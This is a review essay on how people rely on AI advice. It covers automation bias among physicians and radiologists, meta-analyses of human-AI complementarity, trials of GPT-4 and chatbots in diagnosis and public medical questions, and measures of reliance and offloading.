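The study's measure cannot establish that wrong lists harmed physicians' diagnoses, because it counts unchanged answers together with those that got worse. Physicians cannot pick the right diagnosis from a list that omits it, so the odds ratio would be large even if every physician ignored the wrong lists. Measuring the harm would require counting the physicians who started with the right diagnosis and gave it up. The physicians also rated wrong lists as less useful, but they did so after learning the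 true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that anyone noticed the mistake in time.

### Physicians trained to use AI

Hospitals could try to protect doctors from wrong AI advice by teaching them how language models fail. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomized trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o. They reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

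Physicians whose advice contained planted errors reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had none, so the course did not fully protect them. But as Sánchez observes, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. To find out, researchers would need to give right and wrong advice to both trained and untrained physicians and compare how much accuracy each group loses when the advice is wrong.

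The trial's design also affects the size of the loss it can detect. Averaging over all six cases would show only half the loss on the three with errors. The average is lowered further because physicians who chose not to consult the model on those three cases could not be misled. Suppose the planted errors lowered average accuracy by 7 points over six cases. The loss would be 14 points on the three affected cases and, if physicians consulted the model on 70% of those, 20 points for each case in which they saw the wrong advice. The 20-point figure measures the effect of reading wrong advice. A hospital deciding whether to offer the tool needs the 7-point figure, which measures the effect of making a faulty tool available, because voluntary use is closer to how doctors work.

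### Whether experience protects

All three groups of mammogram readers did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, but the very experienced readers did much better than the others when they were wrong. Without a measure of unaided accuracy, we can't tell whether the very experienced readers were less influenced by the suggestions or better at reading those images.

A smaller experiment on brain scans can separate resistance to wrong AI advice from skill at reading scans, because its nine readers examined every scan with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how they rated scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Without AI, the inexperienced group rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable, and so did the very experienced group. With the false marks,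 the inexperienced group did so in only 7 of 30, while the very experienced group still did so in 19. The moderately experienced group went from 18 to 14. Since the inexperienced and very experienced groups did equally well without AI, the very experienced readers' advantage came from resisting the false marks and not from reading these scans better on their own.

With nine readers in total, one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change the result. The total could also have stayed at 19 even though some ratings became worse and others became better.

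For skin lesions, the faulty AI lowered accuracy at every level of experience, although only 14 of the participants tested with it had more than ten years of experience. Across the whole experiment, the least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the model's probabilities, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts probably agreed with the AI more often to begin with, so this gap exaggerates the difference in how the two groups responded to disagreement.

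Experts' confidence seemed to matter more. When they were unsure of their first diagnosis, the ordinary AI raised their accuracy by 13.4 points (6.3 to 20.6). When they were confident, it changed their accuracy by −0.7 points (−6.8 to 5.4). Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. The evidence for such a strong rule is limited, because the study had only 15 experts and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Confident experts still switched in about 30% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI's top diagnosis, so confidence only partly protected them from faulty advice.

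Experience can also reduce the benefit from right advice. In the blood disease study, the model's lists significantly improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not haematologists but had no significant effect on those of haematologists, who already did well. The dermatology participants in Liu's data resisted most advice, right or wrong. Experience seems to make doctors harder to influence, but there is much less evidence that it makes them better at telling an AI's mistakes from its good advice. Testing this would require counting how often novices and experts switch to right and wrong advice on the same cases.

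### Comparing the losses

Wrong advice seems to have lowered accuracy by 60 points among the least experienced mammogram readers, compared with accuracy when the advice was right. It seems to have lowered accuracy by 11 points among Jabbour's clinicians, compared with accuracy without AI, and by 6 points among the skin lesion participants, compared with their own first answers.

The results are closer when wrong advice is compared with correct advice. In Jabbour's experiment, accuracy was 4.4 points above the baseline with the standard model and 11.3 below it with the biased one, a difference of about 16 points. For skin lesions, the median gain of 9.5 points and the median loss of 6.3 also add up to about 16. The comparison is rough because the standard models made some mistakes too, and Jabbour's gain comes from clinicians who saw explanations.

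Even so, the difference of 37 to 60 points for mammograms is much larger. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may have made those radiologists more trusting. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also be hard to tell apart, so a wrong suggestion may often have looked reasonable. The radiologists also gave no initial answers, whereas people judging skin lesions had already committed to a diagnosis. Because the experiments differ in all these ways and in specialty, they cannot show which difference matters.

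### The average effect of an AI that is usually right

The average effect depends on how often the advice is wrong, as with Shaw and Nave's chatbot. If Jabbour's clinicians saw the biased model's predictions in 10% of cases and the standard model's in the rest, their accuracy would rise by about 2.8 points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 11.3). The gain would disappear if the biased predictions made up 28% of cases. The inexperienced mammogram readers would be about 62% accurate if the system were wrong in 30% of cases, as it was in the last 40 mammograms, and about 77% accurate if it were wrong in 5%.

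The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, measured the average effect of AI support in practice by randomly assigning almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading (a ratio of 1.29, with a 95% interval of 1.09 to 1.51), and took 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 (a ratio of 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.18). The trial compared two ways of organizing screening, not the same radiologist with and without advice, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

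The trial and the eye-tracking experiment can both be right. Suppose an AI marks 85 of 100 cancers and misses 15. If readers find 39% of the missed ones instead of 71%, they lose about 5 cancers. They would offset this loss by finding an additional 6% of the 85 that the AI marks. Any gain beyond that would raise the overall detection rate, although patients whose cancers the AI missed would still be worse off than without it.

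A model's average accuracy also applies only to the kind of cases it was measured on. Tschandl and colleagues tested their skin lesion model on photographs that patients had taken themselves, which included poor images and types of lesion absent from its training data. The model gave the right specific diagnosis for 53.9% of them, compared with 76.2% for the images it was built for. A doctor who had learned to rely on the model with the better images would get wrong advice almost twice as often with the patients' photographs, possibly without any warning on the screen.

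## When people with AI do worse than the AI alone

People can gain from an AI's advice and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

### The average across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met their conditions. A paper had to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the person with AI, which ruled out the many studies that didn't test the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

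The experiments measured performance in different units, so the researchers converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of scores within the groups, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimation in small samples. If people with AI average 76%, people alone average 70% and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.6. The 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes because many tested several conditions.

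People with AI did better on average than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). That is a loss of 2.3 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 points, and 4.6 if it is 20.

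The loss came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than people alone. In those experiments, people with AI beat people alone by 0.74 but trailed the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71), which put them a little over halfway from the level of people alone to that of the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination showed complementarity, beating people alone by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

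| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the errors of people and the AI were independent, exactly one of them would be right in about 48% of cases in the hotel task. People with AI chose correctly in about 60% of those cases, compared with 69% if they had always copied the AI. In the bird task, exactly one would be right in about 36% of cases, and people with AI chose correctly in about 86% of those, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. People were therefore much better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's when they knew the subject, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

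### How far the average applies

The results varied widely. Sampling error explains only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better party, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular system. But the average does not depend on any single paper, since g stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when each paper was left out in turn.

The effect varied with the type of task, with an average g of −0.27 for choices between fixed options and 0.19 for tasks such as writing a text or making an image. The second average comes from only 34 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48). Whether the AI gave explanations or confidence scores made no detectable difference.

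Statistical tests of the comparison with people alone found signs that studies were more likely to be published if AI helped people, so the benefit of 0.64 may be too high. The tests found no such bias in the comparison with the better of the person and the AI, but that comparison has a different small bias. If the two are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, and the combination is compared with that higher score. If both are truly right 70% of the time and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the higher score will average about 71.1%. A combination that is also right 70% of the time would then appear about 1.1 points worse.

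The age of the systems is a bigger limitation. Margondai, Rader and colleagues point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of the experiments predate today's leading language models, and that many used simple classifiers. Newer models beat people at more tasks, and people with AI fell furthest behind the AI alone where the AI was better than people, so the gap could have grown. But people can question a language model about its answer, which they could not do with a classifier, and that might help them use it better.

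### Physicians with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that GPT-4 alone did much better than physicians who used it. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use Google and medical reference works. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, named the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

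Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the six cases to GPT-4 themselves, three times each, its median score was 92%, well above that of the physicians who had access to it. They estimated its lead over the physicians without GPT-4 at 16 points (2 to 30).

Goh and colleagues lost three of the 25 transcripts, but in the other 22 every physician consulted GPT-4 at least once. Physicians with GPT-4 took about 82 seconds less per case, but the confidence interval runs from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more, so it isn't clear that they saved time.

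GPT-4's 92% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of diagnoses it got right. The scoring rules appear to allow 19 points per case, with 12 for the findings for and against the three diagnoses and only 2 for the final diagnosis. A physician who named the right disease but left the opposing findings blank would lose 6 points, or 32% of the total. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of those without it of being at least partly right (0.9 to 4.0). This difference is not statistically significant, but the benefit could be larger than the 2-percentage-point difference in total score suggests.

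### Is the AI-alone score a fair comparison?

The researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, following published advice and refining it over several attempts. The physicians got no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used the model at most once before. The 92% therefore reflects GPT-4 with expert users, and a physician typing a quick question may have received much worse answers. ChatBench showed that a model's score can depend heavily on the format of the question.

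The written cases also suited the model because clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients, selected the relevant facts and put them in order. Goh and colleagues warn that the result does not show how well a model would do these parts of a doctor's work and does not justify letting a model diagnose patients unsupervised.

The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. A language model can fill in every field in seconds, while the physicians took about nine minutes per case and had to type each finding. They may have lost some points because they lacked time or patience rather than knowledge. Researchers could check this by comparing the physicians and the model on the final diagnosis alone, or by giving the physicians unlimited time.

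Six cases are also very few, which is one reason the interval for the model's lead is so wide. Running the model three times on each case shows how consistent its answers are, but not how well it would do on other cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, also notes that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory.

The comparison was unusually fair in one respect. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Many other experiments use public cases, and if a model has memorized some of the answers, its score will overstate how well it would do on new patients. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, took their cases from a medical journal's image quiz. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen some of them, but argue that it made too many mistakes to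 have simply memorized the answers.

A hospital may also be unable to use the AI alone, whatever its score. Vaccaro and colleagues write that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between people with AI and people alone. They add that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when they lower average accuracy. The AI-alone score is still useful in these settings because it shows how much good advice people had but did not use.

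### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the problem of prompting by showing people the AI's predictions directly. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays, shown alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays. It gave the probability of each possible condition and did not see the clinical history.

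The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although seeing the clinical history did. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account, moving their own probabilities towards them. Their accuracy improved when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident.

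Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. Kong and colleagues modelled this double-counting of shared evidence.

It may seem odd that someone could underweight the AI and still move too far towards it. The following formula, a simplified version of the model, shows how this happens:

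new odds = own odds × (likelihood ratio)^b

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the AI's output if the disease is present, divided by its probability if the disease is absent. The exponent b is the weight given to the AI, where 1 is correct and any lower value indicates automation neglect.

In an invented example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 40%, which is odds of 0.67. The AI's output alone has a likelihood ratio of 4, but it mostly reflects the same shadow, so for someone who has already seen the shadow the ratio is only 1.2. The correct odds are 0.67 × 1.2 = 0.8, a probability of 44%. If she ignores the overlap and raises the AI's ratio of 4 to the power b = 0.5, she gets odds of 0.67 × 4^0.5 = 1.33, or 57%. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, she should report pneumonia only above 50%, so the AI has led her to report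 it when she should not.

In this model, automation neglect alone cannot make people less accurate, because they still adjust their judgments in the right direction, just not far enough. The fall in accuracy for some predictions therefore points to the second mistake, which telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not correct.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out whether the AI, a radiologist, or both should judge each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. A radiologist with AI would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information.

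### Three explanations and how to separate them

At least three things could explain the gap in Goh's trial. Physicians may have rejected correct advice. They may have used the tool poorly and received worse advice than the researchers did. Or they may have had no useful information to add, so departing from the model's answer usually led to a worse one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
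|---|---|
| Rejecting right advice | The model gave the right answer in the conversation, but the physician did not use it |
| Poor use of the tool | The model's answers in the conversations were worse than its answers to the researchers' prompt |
| Nothing to add | When physicians edit the model's best answer, the score falls on average |

The saved transcripts could help test the first two explanations. Goh and colleagues suggest that training physicians to prompt, or building ready-made prompts into medical software, might help, but they tested neither. A new trial could randomly give some physicians the chat window and others the model's finished answer to an expert prompt. If the second group scored close to 92%, poor use of the tool would explain most of the gap. If it still scored about 76%, physicians would have to be rejecting good answers or making them worse.

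To test the third explanation, researchers could also give some physicians information the model lacks, such as what they learn from talking with the patient. If physicians had nothing to add before, the extra information should let them improve on the model's answer.

The radiology experiment rules out poor prompting as a general explanation, because the radiologists had nothing to prompt. They also had something to add when they saw the clinical history. Other experiments also support the explanation that people fail to take right advice. In ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people who disagreed with the advice adopted it in only 34% of cases when it was right, and rejected it in 80% of cases when it was wrong.

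More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and their importance probably depends on the task. For example, chatbot users have to ask good questions, while radiologists who are shown a probability only have to decide how much weight to give it. In Goh's trial, physicians who already used GPT-4 more than monthly scored 5 points higher with it than without it (−7 to 16), while less frequent users scored 0.5 points lower with it (−8 to 7). Experience with the tool may matter, but these groups are too small to establish that.

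### Feedback and learning

People may also do worse than the AI because the experiment gives them no chance to learn when the AI is right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers.

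People with AI did slightly worse without feedback than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.17), and slightly better with feedback (g = 0.12). The difference between the two conditions was uncertain, but it was larger when the AI explained its answers.

| AI with explanations | Effect sizes | Average g (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
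| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

People can check an AI's explanation, and they may learn from feedback which explanations to believe. Without feedback, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

However, none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so those with feedback may differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for the characteristics in the original meta-analysis one at a time, but this does not rule out other differences. Jones and colleagues did randomize feedback in their experiments, and found that it made people more likely to accept a wrong answer from an advisor that had always been right before. Feedback may therefore raise average accuracy while making rare errors more harmful.

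### Later trials with better results

GPT-4 did help physicians in a trial on managing patients rather than diagnosing them. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases, using either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. According to the review of surgical care, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may explain part of the gain, since people who spend longer on an open question can give a more complete answer.

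*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial that started from Goh's result and tested a different way for physicians and the model to work together. Physicians used a custom version of GPT-4, instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis, instead of an ordinary chatbot. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, cite recent trials as suggesting that gains may depend on training or a collaborative workflow, and not on access to a model alone.

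In their own experiment, doctors did not need to prompt the AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

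| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| First diagnosis matched the AI's when the AI was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% |

The first difference was statistically significant (P = 0.01), but the second was not (P = 0.08). Unlike Goh's control group, the doctors without AI could not look anything up, which makes a benefit from AI easier to find. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

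For the last row, the control group is the unassisted consultations, in which the assistant ran in the background but the doctor could not see its suggestions. Compared with this group, seeing a wrong suggestion seems to have added about 17 percentage points, not 55.8, and even that could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

In this setting, the assistant receives only what the patient tells the doctor, so its accuracy depends on the doctor's questions. Testing the assistant alone on a written summary of the case would give it information it might never receive in a consultation. The background suggestions offer a fairer comparison, because they drew on a doctor's questions but did not influence that doctor.

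In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), the cardiologists had more information than the AI. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another used AMIE, a Google system adapted to the task with specialists' feedback on nine cases. AMIE received written test reports, while the cardiologists could also see the original heart traces and scans.

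Specialists who did not know which assessment involved AMIE preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. In one case, AMIE's output described two measurements of heart function as contradictory. A cardiologist checked the records and found that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, whose dates AMIE did not have. In this study, physicians could add to the AI's answer, which may have been harder with Goh's self-contained cases.

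These results cannot show that the adapted system closed the gap in Goh's trial, because the tasks and scoring differed. Specialists may also prefer an assessment because it is more complete. With the AI's assistance, the share of assessments with missing content fell from 37.4% to 17.8%, but specialists found no clear difference in the quality of the clinical reasoning.

### Checking court documents

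An AI can also help people by showing them where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor without a response from the defendant. Reviewers must check whether the filings, about 55 pages per case, meet requirements such as a valid sworn declaration. The AI recommends an answer for each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents.

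In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the AI were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were greatest for requirements that take a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%. Three trained law students per case determined the right answers by majority vote, because the court's own decisions contained mistakes.

The comparison with unaided students shows that the AI helped its users, but not that users with the AI did better than the AI alone. Such complementarity is more plausible here than in many advice experiments, because a reviewer can check the recommendation against a quotation from the file. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that people could check reduced over-reliance. Their study did not compare recommendations with and without quotations, so we don't know how much the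 quotations contributed.

### Combining independent answers

If people use advice badly, it may be better not to show it to them. In their reanalysis of ten datasets, Berger and colleagues tested a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer is final; if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

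The rule was more accurate than people who were shown the advice in all ten datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, reviews and re-arrest. The advantage ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and averaged 4.45 (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). When the advice came with explanations, the rule still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, all in the hotel review task, where people alone did little better than guessing.

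The rule does better mainly because it sides with the AI more often. In the datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. The table applies the average rates that Berger and colleagues report to those 34 cases.

| How the disagreement ends | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right answers out of 34 |
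|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees the advice and decides | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| The AI's answer always wins | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

The tie-breaker was about as good as the advised person at telling the two kinds of disagreement apart. Adding the two rates gives 118% for the tie-breaker and 114% for the advised person, compared with 100% for deciding at random. But the tie-breaker agreed with the AI far more often, and the AI was usually right. On these averages, the rule did no better than copying the AI every time, although the result varied between datasets.

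Whether the rule can beat the AI depends on how good the people are. If all errors are independent, the two people are each right with probability p and the AI with probability a, then

accuracy of the rule = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

In the 100-case example, the person is right 65% of the time and the AI 80%, which gives 78.7%. This is better than the 75% she achieved with advice but worse than the AI alone. The rule beats the AI only if

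a < p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

For people who are right 65% of the time, the AI must be right less than 77.5% of the time for people with AI to do better than the AI alone. For people who are right 80% of the time, the limit is about 94%. Overlapping errors change these limits. In the datasets, the tie-breaker rejected wrong AI answers 47% of the time, less often than a coin toss would, which suggests that people often made the same mistakes as the AI.

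The rule also takes more human work, because a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra opinion. A fair test would give the advised group the same amount of human time, for example by letting a second advised person settle the doubtful cases. An organization could limit the cost by using junior staff for the first answer and experts only for the disagreements.

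Berger and colleagues calculated the rule's results by combining answers that people had already given without seeing any advice, so no one in these datasets made decisions using the rule. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might work more carefully or guess which answer came from the AI. To find out whether the rule keeps its advantage in practice, researchers would have to randomly assign cases to the rule or to ordinary AI advice.

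## Reliance on conversational AI

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenters fixed the AI's advice in advance, so everyone with the same case saw the same recommendation. In a conversation, the person decides what to ask and which facts to mention, and the advice depends on both. A reply may be partly right and partly wrong, or contain arguments for several options without a recommendation. Someone who starts a chat without an opinion may form one while reading the replies, so there may be no initial answer to record.

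Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user choosing between options A and B. If she accepts a model's argument for A but still chooses B, it is unclear whether she relied on the model. The agreement rate would count this as rejecting the advice, even if the argument changed how she thought about the choice.

### Which measures still work

| Measure | Use in a conversation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without AI | Works as before if the task has a right answer |
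| AI-alone score | Works, but users may give the model less information than the tester does |
| Agreement rate | Works only if the model commits to one answer |
| Switch rate, RAIR and RSR | Also need an initial answer from before the conversation |
| Weight of advice | Works only if the model names a number |

Experimenters can apply the older measures to a conversation by recording participants' initial answers and telling the model which answer to argue for, as Jones and colleagues did with their always-wrong advisor. But a model with an assigned answer doesn't respond to users as an ordinary chatbot would.

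RAIR and RSR are harder to interpret with an ordinary chatbot because users influence whether its advice is right. Suppose there are equally many careful and careless users, and careful users get right advice in 90% of conversations while careless users get it in 60%. Careful users then receive 60% of the right advice but only 20% of the wrong advice. Differences between careful and careless users may therefore explain part of any difference in how people respond to right and wrong advice.

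### Members of the public with medical questions

Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the experiment as the largest user study of language models for this purpose. According to a Reuters story reprinted by Newsmax as *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, used either a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, or their usual resources, such as an internet search or the National Health Service website.

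Participants read a detailed description of symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. They then had to identify the condition and choose a course of action, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home. A panel of doctors had determined the right action.

| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

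People who used a model did no better than the control group at identifying conditions or choosing actions. The models alone scored at least 60 percentage points higher than the people using them on conditions, and at least 12 points higher on actions. The conversations did not cause all of the wrong actions, because the models alone chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases.

The researchers studied about 30 conversations in detail and found that people often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information. The chatbots' replies were sometimes misleading or incorrect, which caused further errors. In one conversation about the brain bleed, a participant mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in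 a dark room. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from user error.

The last possible loss is that the chatbot suggests the right condition but the user doesn't choose it. Leaving aside people who find the condition without the chatbot's help, final accuracy is

accuracy = share of conversations in which the model suggests the right condition × share of those in which the user chooses it

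If the chatbot suggests the right condition in 40% of conversations and users choose it in 80% of those, accuracy is 32%. Accuracy is also 32% if the two rates are swapped. The chatbot needs to ask better questions in the first case, while users need help picking the right suggestion from the others in the second. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases using final answers alone, so they have to count the suggestions in the transcripts.

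The comparison with the control group shows that access to these chatbots didn't improve people's decisions, but it doesn't measure reliance. Someone who ignored good advice and someone who followed bad advice would both have given a wrong answer. Goh's trial found a similar gap between a model alone and physicians using it, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

Ethan Goh, who led that trial, told CNA that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up scenario. Real patients could do worse than the participants, who had all the relevant facts in front of them, because patients have to work out which of their symptoms matter. But they could also do better, because they can answer follow-up questions that the scenario didn't cover. OpenAI told CNA that it had since phased out the model in the study and that its newer ones were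 much better at health questions. The newer models should score higher on their own, but only another experiment with users can show whether they narrow the gap.

### Proposals for measuring longer exchanges

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three changes to how researchers measure reliance on language models. The first is to measure the model's influence at several points and levels of detail. For a written text, researchers could compare the user's draft with the final version by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, or by comparing the meaning of individual sentences and paragraphs. In a long conversation, they could check whether an early suggestion still influences later decisions. But people also revise their drafts without AI, so researchers need a control group to show how much a text would have changed anyway.

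The second proposal is to judge reliance by its outcome when a question has no single right answer. Reliance is appropriate if the user achieves the desired outcome. Over-reliance is relying on the model and not achieving that outcome, and under-reliance is missing an outcome that relying on the model would have achieved. For personal advice, researchers might have to wait weeks to learn the outcome.

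This would let researchers score reliance on questions such as which job to take, but it shares a problem with the case-by-case scores. Someone who follows sound advice but is unlucky counts as over-relying. So does someone who gets a correct formula from the model but then makes an arithmetic mistake.

The third proposal is to record other behaviour alongside reliance, such as whether people open sources, ask follow-up questions or become more confident. People who often follow a model but rarely check it may be over-relying even if its answers happened to be right in the experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that there is little evidence so far of harm from over-reliance on language models, and argue that this is partly because researchers lack valid ways to measure it. Better measures could also show that the problem is smaller than they expect.

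### The offloading score

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the work in a task people hand over to an AI. It uses a language model to simulate what people would do without AI, whereas earlier designs used people's initial answers or a control group.

1. Software records the user's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and language models turn the recording into a list of n steps, such as writing a piece of code or testing a page.
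2. GPT-5.2 marks the steps in which the user had help from an AI.
3. For each of these steps, GPT-5.2 writes the steps that an average person would have taken to achieve the same thing without AI.
4. Replacing the AI-assisted steps with these simulated ones gives a longer list of m steps.

The score is the share of steps that the AI saved:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a programmer takes 150 steps, 25 of them with AI, and the simulation replaces each of the 25 with six human steps. Then m is 125 + 150 = 275, and the score is (275 − 150)/275, or 0.45. With three human steps for each, the score would be 0.25, and with ten it would be 0.60. The programmer's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the score depends heavily on the language model's estimate of how many steps a person would need.

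To test the simulation, Padmakumar and colleagues asked twenty participants to each rate five simulated alternatives to their own AI-assisted steps. Participants agreed that the alternative was reasonable in over 60% of cases and disagreed in 15%. These ratings support the content of the simulated steps but not their number, which is all the formula uses. The scores changed little when the researchers used a smaller model from the same company or paraphrased some of the steps. This suggests the method is consistent, but both models could overestimate human effort by the same amount.

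The researchers also replaced some AI-assisted steps with their simulated human versions. The score fell by 12.9% when they replaced a fifth of the AI-assisted steps. This is a weak test, because replacing steps raises n and leaves m the same, which lowers the score by definition.

In the main test, 40 freelance developers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. The researchers randomly gave them either one hour or four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group a higher score. The one-hour group averaged 0.451 and the four-hour group 0.308 (p = 0.018). The groups did not differ significantly in the number of interactions with the AI, the share of code it wrote, the share of time spent using it or the mental effort developers reported.

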